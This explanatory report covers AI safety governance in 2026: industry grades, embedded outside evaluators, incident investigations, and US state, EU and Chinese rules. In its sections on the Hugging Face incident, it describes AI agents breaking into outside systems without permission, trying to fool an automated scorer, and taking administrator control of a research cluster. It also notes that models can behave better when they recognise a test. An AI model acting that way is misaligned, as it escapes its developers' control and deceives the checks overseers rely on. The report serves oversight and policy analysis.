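The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in each area, from A (4 points) to F (0 points). Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

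| Developer | Overall grade and score | Safety framework | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |

The last column grades plans for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, the industry's weakest area. The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades. xAI had thresholds, but reviewers found no procedure linking them to release decisions, so crossing one had no set consequence. Reviewers couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group.

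Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, looked only at the frameworks. They drew 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scored all twelve companies on each, and published a quotation and a reason for every score. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Those scores look very poor, partly because the study applies the standards of much older industries to a young one. A fairer comparison may be with a hypothetical company that matched the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

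The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20%, against 75% for the imaginary company. Governance includes audit, board oversight, risk culture, who makes decisions, who can challenge them and what the company discloses. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Companies could make these changes without new scientific discoveries, which testing for dangerous abilities still requires.

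### What the grades can miss

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company could therefore raise its score just by publishing a better document. Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34%, the highest score, was for a framework it replaced about two months later.

The index covers more than documents, but it still depends on what companies reveal. In July it ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence collected up to June 3. By then, OpenAI's agents were already getting onto the internet without permission, but the reviewers couldn't have known. Their grade was a fair judgment of OpenAI's published tests, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about whether the company was watching its own agents.

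The graders have their own views on how AI should be developed. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the uncontrolled development of powerful AI. Elon Musk, who now runs xAI, gave it $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. Its reviewers are mostly academics, and at least two, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the campaigner Sneha Revanur, have publicly pressed for stricter rules. Two of the 37 headings are whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on superintelligence, and whether the company answered the institute's survey.

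SaferAI has a smaller conflict of the same kind. Its criteria come from a 2025 paper by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the study, so companies lose marks when they don't manage risk the way SaferAI recommends. These conflicts don't make the grades wrong. Musk's old donation evidently didn't help xAI, and SaferAI publishes its reasons, so anyone can dispute a score. But a reader who doubts that AI could threaten human survival has reason to give the overall letter grades less weight than specific findings, such as the lack of auditors.

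### Are voluntary promises worth having?

Supporters argue that voluntary commitments can take effect faster than laws. The White House pledge set a deadline for hiring auditors about three months after it was signed, and Congress rarely moves that fast. Duball reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, considers the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. A company can revise its framework in a week, and its staff know more about the models than any legislator does. Londono sees the pledge as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

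Voluntary commitments can also become law. When one company commits to something difficult, such as publishing detailed thresholds, its rivals cannot easily call it impractical. Safety frameworks began as one company's voluntary idea, and California and the EU now base legal duties on them. Legislators would probably have written something worse if they had started from nothing in 2023.

These advantages depend on companies using their freedom well, and a developer that can tighten a rule in a week can loosen one just as quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that letting companies assess themselves has a poor record in many industries. The best evidence that companies can hold themselves to their commitments is OpenAI's summer pause, but it came after the Hugging Face break-in, and nobody can say whether the framework alone would have been enough to cause it.

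Making safety commitments legally enforceable can also encourage companies to write vaguer ones. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a breach is still unclear. A company that writes "we will stop training if the model can do this" risks a fine and a public dispute. If it writes instead that it "may consider" pausing "as appropriate", a court has no promise to enforce. Stelling and colleagues found phrases of this kind in most frameworks.

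## What would make outside evaluation independent?

A company that makes vague promises will probably also be lenient in judging whether it has kept them. To correct for this, the White House pledge requires an outside auditor or evaluator, but it doesn't specify what that outsider may see or publish. A company could therefore keep the pledge while telling the public almost nothing.

"Independent" is vague, so it helps to ask about the specific terms of an evaluation. These include who chose the evaluator, who pays it, what it may see and for how long, and who decides which questions it can investigate. They also include whether the company can cut or delay the report, and whether anyone has to act on bad findings.

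Relying on developers for access may threaten an evaluator's independence more than being paid by them. METR takes no fee from the developers it assesses, and it reported in its list of updates in August 2026 that it had about $71 million in funding commitments. But it still needs access to unreleased models, which only the developers can give. A developer might not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it, and losing access could hurt the evaluator more than losing a fee.

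The table applies these questions to three arrangements from 2026. In the last two, the evaluators are embedded, meaning their staff work inside the company.

| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator | Who pays | What it may see | How long | Scope | Cuts and delays | If the findings are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August | OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI supplied computing | About 1,300 agent transcripts and some staff, but not the main model | Six days on site | Set by OpenAI: the agents' behaviour, mostly July 7 to 13 | OpenAI could redact | Nobody has to act |
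| METR at Anthropic, from October | Anthropic | METR's policy is to take no fee | Internal tools, much as an employee would | Ongoing | Broad: models, training, safety practices and incidents | Anthropic can redact but not veto | Nobody has to act |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, from November | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's staff | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing | Selected models, data and staff; no internal Slack | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Agreed with OpenAI, separately for each assessor | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays | Transluce's full findings go to a committee that can halt a release |

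### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and published a 91-page report. It corrected the public story in at least one important way. Most of the agents that joined the attack were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. As Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* explains, people had assumed that the agents were after the answers to their test, but the agents already had a way to get those.

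The terms were narrow, though. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. Platformer points out that the outside investigation also left out what happened next, when agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between July 13 and 19. The public has only OpenAI's brief account of what is perhaps the most alarming part of the incident.

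The investigators also couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could test what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances.

In OpenAI's defence, it let the investigators in when no law required it to. It had planned a two-day visit and invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. It redacted almost nothing that mattered to their conclusions, and Greenblatt called its sharing of transcripts and staff time "an excellent precedent". According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was acting as OpenAI's adviser.

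METR had asked for much more in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log every case of an agent acting against its developer's or user's intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a May report.

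An investigation of this kind would first establish what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further. It would then look for the cause. Suppose a model hacks its way out of a test because its training rewarded high scores however it got them. Better security on the test computers would stop that escape, but the next model trained the same way would learn the same habit. An investigator has to examine the training to find this cause.

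METR therefore wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour went away. METR expected this to take weeks or months, but accepted that a narrower inquiry could get the basic facts out sooner.

The August investigation was a narrower inquiry of that sort. It explains what the agents did far better than how they came to behave that way.

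### Anthropic lets METR in

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

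The first big test of these terms came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

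Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival would want details of how a company speeds up its research. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might disagree. The August report on OpenAI drew on much less evidence, but readers could check more of it.

Even so, the report made people in the field worry about how close companies are to having AI build better AI on its own, and some called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

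Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet both conditions. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is harder to judge because it announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it benefits when customers trust Anthropic's products. Anthropic gives evaluators other than METR less access and less freedom to publish.

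### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes a different job for each of four organisations. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

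Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail and says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released. They can ask for more, and will publish any requests that OpenAI refuses. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal model drove the Hugging Face attack, so if Transluce found a similar danger in another internal model, it couldn't tell the public.

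Transluce could still report a bad finding to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings and to which Transluce can take disputes about access. The committee can act on a bad finding because it has the power to halt a release. Nobody has described an equivalent arrangement at Anthropic, where METR's access is otherwise much better.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unflattering.

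Its terms for talking to staff are stricter. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company has some reason to require confirmation, because casual remarks can be wrong. But an employee who remembers the October dismissals and expects OpenAI to hear about the conversation may well keep quiet.

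Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The company replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily and thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House pledge, but says it falls short of what Altman promised. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it would be odd to count it as an outside check.

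METR's part is the most promising. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is examining and can test versions of the model saved during the run. That is closer to the root-cause investigation it asked for in July.

### What older inspectors can do

Before 2002, the managers of American companies often had a large say in choosing their auditors, who also sold them consulting. In 2000, the year before it went bankrupt, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

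Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors rather than managers hire the auditor and set its fee. The auditor can't sell the same company most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge must leave that audit after five years. The act also created a public board to inspect audit firms and punish those that break the rules, and it made it illegal for executives to mislead an auditor.

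A listed company can dismiss its auditor, but it has to tell investors, disclose any recent disagreements and let the auditor respond. AI evaluators have no such protection. A developer could easily offer similar protection by promising to announce whenever it ends or reduces an evaluator's access and to let the evaluator respond. OpenAI could also have its safety committee choose the assessors, as independent directors choose an auditor.

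Copying an auditor's standards would be harder. An auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed rules that thousands of other companies also follow. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) warns that the science is not yet mature enough to speak of "auditing" AI companies. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather evaluators acted like scientists, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other experts could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and a lenient evaluator would be easier to spot.

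Her argument is strong for questions such as whether a model would ever try to seize control, but many useful questions are much simpler. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and METR published the results in October. One of their findings was that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. People can understand that problem without a new science of AI risk. OpenAI has since started monitoring every such run for its most capable models.

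Amodei has in mind a different precedent, the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. US law lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose or dismiss them, and the regulator can order it to fix what they find. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

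Even so, METR has the advantage that it can publish findings, which a bank examiner normally has to keep secret. Legal power also doesn't guarantee that supervisors will use it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks.

For incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, air accident investigation is a better comparison. The US National Transportation Safety Board can enter a crash site, demand records and compel witnesses to testify. It decides what to investigate and for how long. Manufacturers and airlines help because they know the aircraft best, but the board sets the terms. In June 2024, after Boeing shared details of an investigation with reporters, the board cut off Boeing's access to the information the board had gathered. At OpenAI, the investigators were there by invitation,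 and the company decided what they could see.

The board can recommend changes but can't order them, and the Department of Transportation has to answer its recommendations within 90 days. Courts can't use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies one less reason to resist them. AI developers have no comparable protection, so a company facing lawsuits has a motive to keep an investigator's questions narrow.

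### Friends, secrets and tests

Evaluators and developers mostly come from the same small community. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who has since helped oversee both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would force METR to step aside, since an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

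Applying those rules strictly today might leave hardly anyone who understands the models. Cooling-off periods are a reasonable compromise, and OpenAI lists them among its protocols, along with disclosure of conflicts. But they don't solve everything. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board that inspects auditors, and some of them helped it get confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to check. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

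Wider access also gives spies and thieves more people to target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that others probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment, but this gives the developer more control over them, and they can't easily take their evidence with them if the relationship goes wrong.

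AI evaluators also face a difficulty that bank examiners don't, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why testing the finished model shortly before release isn't enough. The other reasons are that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before then, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures and not on the model alone. An embedded evaluator can partly avoid the problem of models recognising tests by reading records of what they did in ordinary work. Apollo plans to examine internal use at OpenAI for this reason. But the records have to be complete and accurate, and METR warned in October that companies should protect the tools that produce them as a critical part of security.

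Someone also has to read the transcripts. If all three investigators were at OpenAI on each of the six days, each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day to get through all of the roughly 1,300. They relied heavily on AI to do the reading, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but Platformer quotes them admitting that they couldn't rule it out and weren't confident they would have noticed.

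## What does the law require of AI developers now?

OpenAI and Anthropic let outside evaluators in voluntarily. In 2028, Illinois will become the first American state to require such checks. The frontier-model laws that matter most to the big American developers today are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has passed nothing comparable, but in June 2026 the federal government showed that it could take a model off the market without such a law.

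### California, New York and Illinois

American states have enacted about 150 AI laws, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), which says three of them appear to be deliberately coordinated: California's *SB 53*, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they put heavier duties on "large" developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They also define catastrophic risk the same way. The table follows the texts of the laws as given by GovBuddy, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

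| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
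| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency agency and the attorney general |
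| Who can seek these penalties | The attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general |

A safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using them internally. None of the laws sets the danger threshold or lists the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The company decides both, and the law then requires it to follow its own framework. The company can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which the law allowed.

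Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but the main penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but hardly any sales could train a frontier model, hide a serious incident and face no fine under these provisions.

New York's law was tougher at first. Legislators cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. They also dropped a requirement for outside audits after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). But the amendment that cut the penalties also created an office for frontier AI that can add reporting duties without a new law. The other two states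 have no such office. Large developers share its running costs, which should make it easier to expand as the work grows. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in that state's law every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

Illinois has revived the audit requirement, and from 2028 a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has followed its framework and published what it must. Neither side may have a financial stake in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of published documents and anything else reasonably necessary, although the developer may require the auditor to read this material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor must also assess internal controls, which Stelling and colleagues found to be among the weakest parts of companies' frameworks.

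An Illinois auditor has a stronger legal footing than METR has at Anthropic, where METR's access depends on the company's goodwill. But the auditor checks only whether a developer kept the promises in its framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. The developer also chooses the auditor and may redact the report before publishing it. The penalty for skipping an audit is at most $1 million the first time, which could be less than the audit would cost.

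Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. The industry may be settling on that standard too. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that one company has released a governance framework designed to fit all three laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a free-market think tank usually wary of regulation, also supports compulsory transparency, calling it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

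### Why the Hugging Face break-in didn't count

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. The law's wording supports that conclusion.

Four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident". The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury or death. The second is a catastrophic risk coming true, which in practice means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher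 risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, and no one has reported damage close to $1 billion. Only the clause on deception is open to dispute, because the agents tried to fool an automated scorer, though apparently not human reviewers. The company itself is the first to judge whether its incident qualifies.

Even with a lower threshold, the report would have come late. The agents first reached the internet in May, but OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to them until July 20. A report would then have been due by about July 23 under New York's rule and by August 4 under California's. Because a reporting deadline starts when the company understands what has happened, it does little to speed up reports from a company that isn't monitoring its systems.

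State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

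### "Trust but verify"

The thinking behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify". The law lets companies design their own precautions but forbids them to lie about them, and the state collects reports of what goes wrong so that legislators can later write better rules. This is a reasonable way to regulate something nobody fully understands, but it depends on verification, which is so far the much less developed part of California's system.

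Suppose a developer's framework promises that outsiders will test its monitoring before each major release, and the company skips the test to save two weeks. Under SB 53, the report it publishes with the model must say how far outsiders were involved. The attorney general can sue if the company admits that they weren't. Claiming that they were would be a second violation, but the law doesn't require anyone to check. The state would probably find out only if an employee spoke up or the evaluator complained. The attorney general can demand documents in an investigation, but needs some reason to start one.

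Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support the approach and want California to carry it out better. They say the state needs to build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also list choices that officials still have to make, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort through incident reports.

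Detail matters because vague promises are hard to enforce. Deciding which companies the law should cover is difficult because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. A threshold of 10^26 training operations will therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models unless it is lowered.

The most worrying gap in these laws concerns AI that takes over AI research, which could make capabilities jump before anyone outside the company notices. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, though they can propose a less frequent schedule. If OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents kept doubling every month, it would grow eightfold between quarterly summaries.

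The public will see less than the state. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Companies can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, though they must describe what they removed and why. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on incidents without naming the companies. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out many details to keep them anonymous.

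The state also has to compete for people who can read these documents critically. One member of the *Trust but Verify* study team has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Every developer of such a model must document it for regulators, give other companies the information they need to build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so the Act covers some models that the three states' laws do not.

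The developer of such a model has to test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act and must show the Commission by other means that it complies.

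Under the code, a developer of a systemic-risk model gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model's risks. It has to publish summaries of these documents only if they are needed to deal with the risks. European officials therefore see more information than Californian officials do, but the public is guaranteed less than in California. The code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm.

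| Type of incident | Deadline after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious break-in counts even if nobody is hurt, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face looks far more reportable there than under California law. But the model behind most of that attack was internal, and the Act governs models on the European market. Its preamble excludes some purely internal uses. If an agent still in testing breaks into a European company's servers, whether its developer has to tell the AI Office may depend on legal arguments about what counts as putting a model on the market.

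The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. No state official in California, New York or Illinois has comparable powers under the new laws. But the Commission has had its powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how well it uses them, and it has to compete with everyone else for scarce experts.

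### What the fines amount to

The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The table compares that limit with SB 53's maximum for a single violation, for one developer with $500 million in annual revenue and another with $20 billion. It assumes that a euro is worth $1.15.

| Annual revenue | Maximum under SB 53 | Share of revenue | Maximum under the EU AI Act | Share of revenue |
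|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million | 0.2% | $17.25 million | 3.45% |
| $20 billion | $1 million | 0.005% | $600 million | 3% |

SB 53's penalty applies only to large developers, which must have revenue of more than $500 million, so the smaller company, at exactly $500 million, would fall just short. Its maximum fine in the EU would be the fixed €15 million, because 3% of its revenue is only $15 million. For companies with revenue above €500 million, the maximum is 3% of revenue, so it grows with the company.

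SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, however large the company. The bigger developer in the table takes in that much every 26 minutes. California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the EU's maximum, and New York, which has a higher penalty for repeat offences, would have to prove 201. A cap set in dollars rises only if legislators change it, and New York's legislators have already lowered one.

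The maximum penalties can mislead, because regulators seldom impose them and both laws tie the amount to how serious the violation was. A lawsuit by California's attorney general would also embarrass a company and might help shareholders sue its directors. But if a week's delay costs a developer $380 million in sales, roughly a week's revenue for the larger company here, the threat of a $1 million fine won't persuade it to wait.

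### What state attorneys general can already do

State attorneys general can also enforce older and sometimes stronger laws. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. If an AI company misled 400,000 Californians about the safety of a chatbot, the maximum penalty could in theory reach $1 billion, a thousand times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

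These powers matter most for harms to individual users, which are too small for the frontier laws to cover. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT and told it to protect young users better. They were reviewing the company's restructuring plan at the time, which gave it a strong reason to respond. California has since passed a separate law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a child, they must also remind the user every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

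State attorneys general have also looked into the Hugging Face break-in, as Sabin reported, even though it didn't count as an incident under SB 53. Such an inquiry can force a company to hand over emails and test records that METR and Redwood Research had no right to see. But attorneys general usually act after someone complains or gets hurt, and they investigate in private. A settlement can end the matter before the public learns what the documents contained.

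### Approval before release in China and the United States

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. Under guidance from 2024, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and check that at least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable. Unacceptable answers include those that discriminate or violate privacy, as well as political content the government forbids. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material. The 2023 rules don't cover models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so they regulate a chatbot's answers to the public much more closely than an agent's actions inside a laboratory.

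No US law requires AI developers to get government permission before releasing a model. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts these events and argues that they amount to licensing in practice.

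That seems broadly right. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, and they let the department require a licence before a company supplies it abroad. A developer with customers around the world can't easily ignore that requirement. Once the government has shown it will use this power, a company asked to delay a release "voluntarily" has to consider what happens if it refuses. But under a true licensing system, every frontier model would need a licence and developers would know how to qualify for one, while the government has intervened in only a few cases.

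The power has an advantage as a safeguard because it worked within days. None of the three state laws lets an official order a dangerous model off the market, and Congress could hardly have passed a law that does in time. Secrecy may also be justified if the worry is that a model can hack a particular system. But as oversight, the power lacks most of what people outside the government need to judge whether officials are using it well.

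The department has published no criteria, so a developer preparing a release can't look up how capable a model has to be before the department steps in, or which safeguards would satisfy it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without criteria, outsiders also can't easily tell caution from favouritism. In February the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses of AI. That doesn't show that the June order was a reprisal, but published criteria would have made it easier to check.

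Companies also have limited ability to appeal. A company can ask the Commerce Department to reconsider, but officials in the same department decide the appeal. Export control law exempts most of these decisions from the court review that other agencies ordinarily face, though a company can still claim that the government has violated the Constitution. It also exempts the department from the usual duty to consult the public before making rules, and keeps much of what companies tell the department confidential.

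The European Commission can also have a model withdrawn, but only on grounds listed in the AI Act. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which is independent of the Commission.

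## What stronger oversight is proposed?

The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, but only on grounds the law sets out. Most proposals for stronger US oversight would give officials a similar power. They differ over what has to go wrong first, who decides, how quickly, and what happens if a company refuses. Some people would give officials no new power.

### The case against a new regulator

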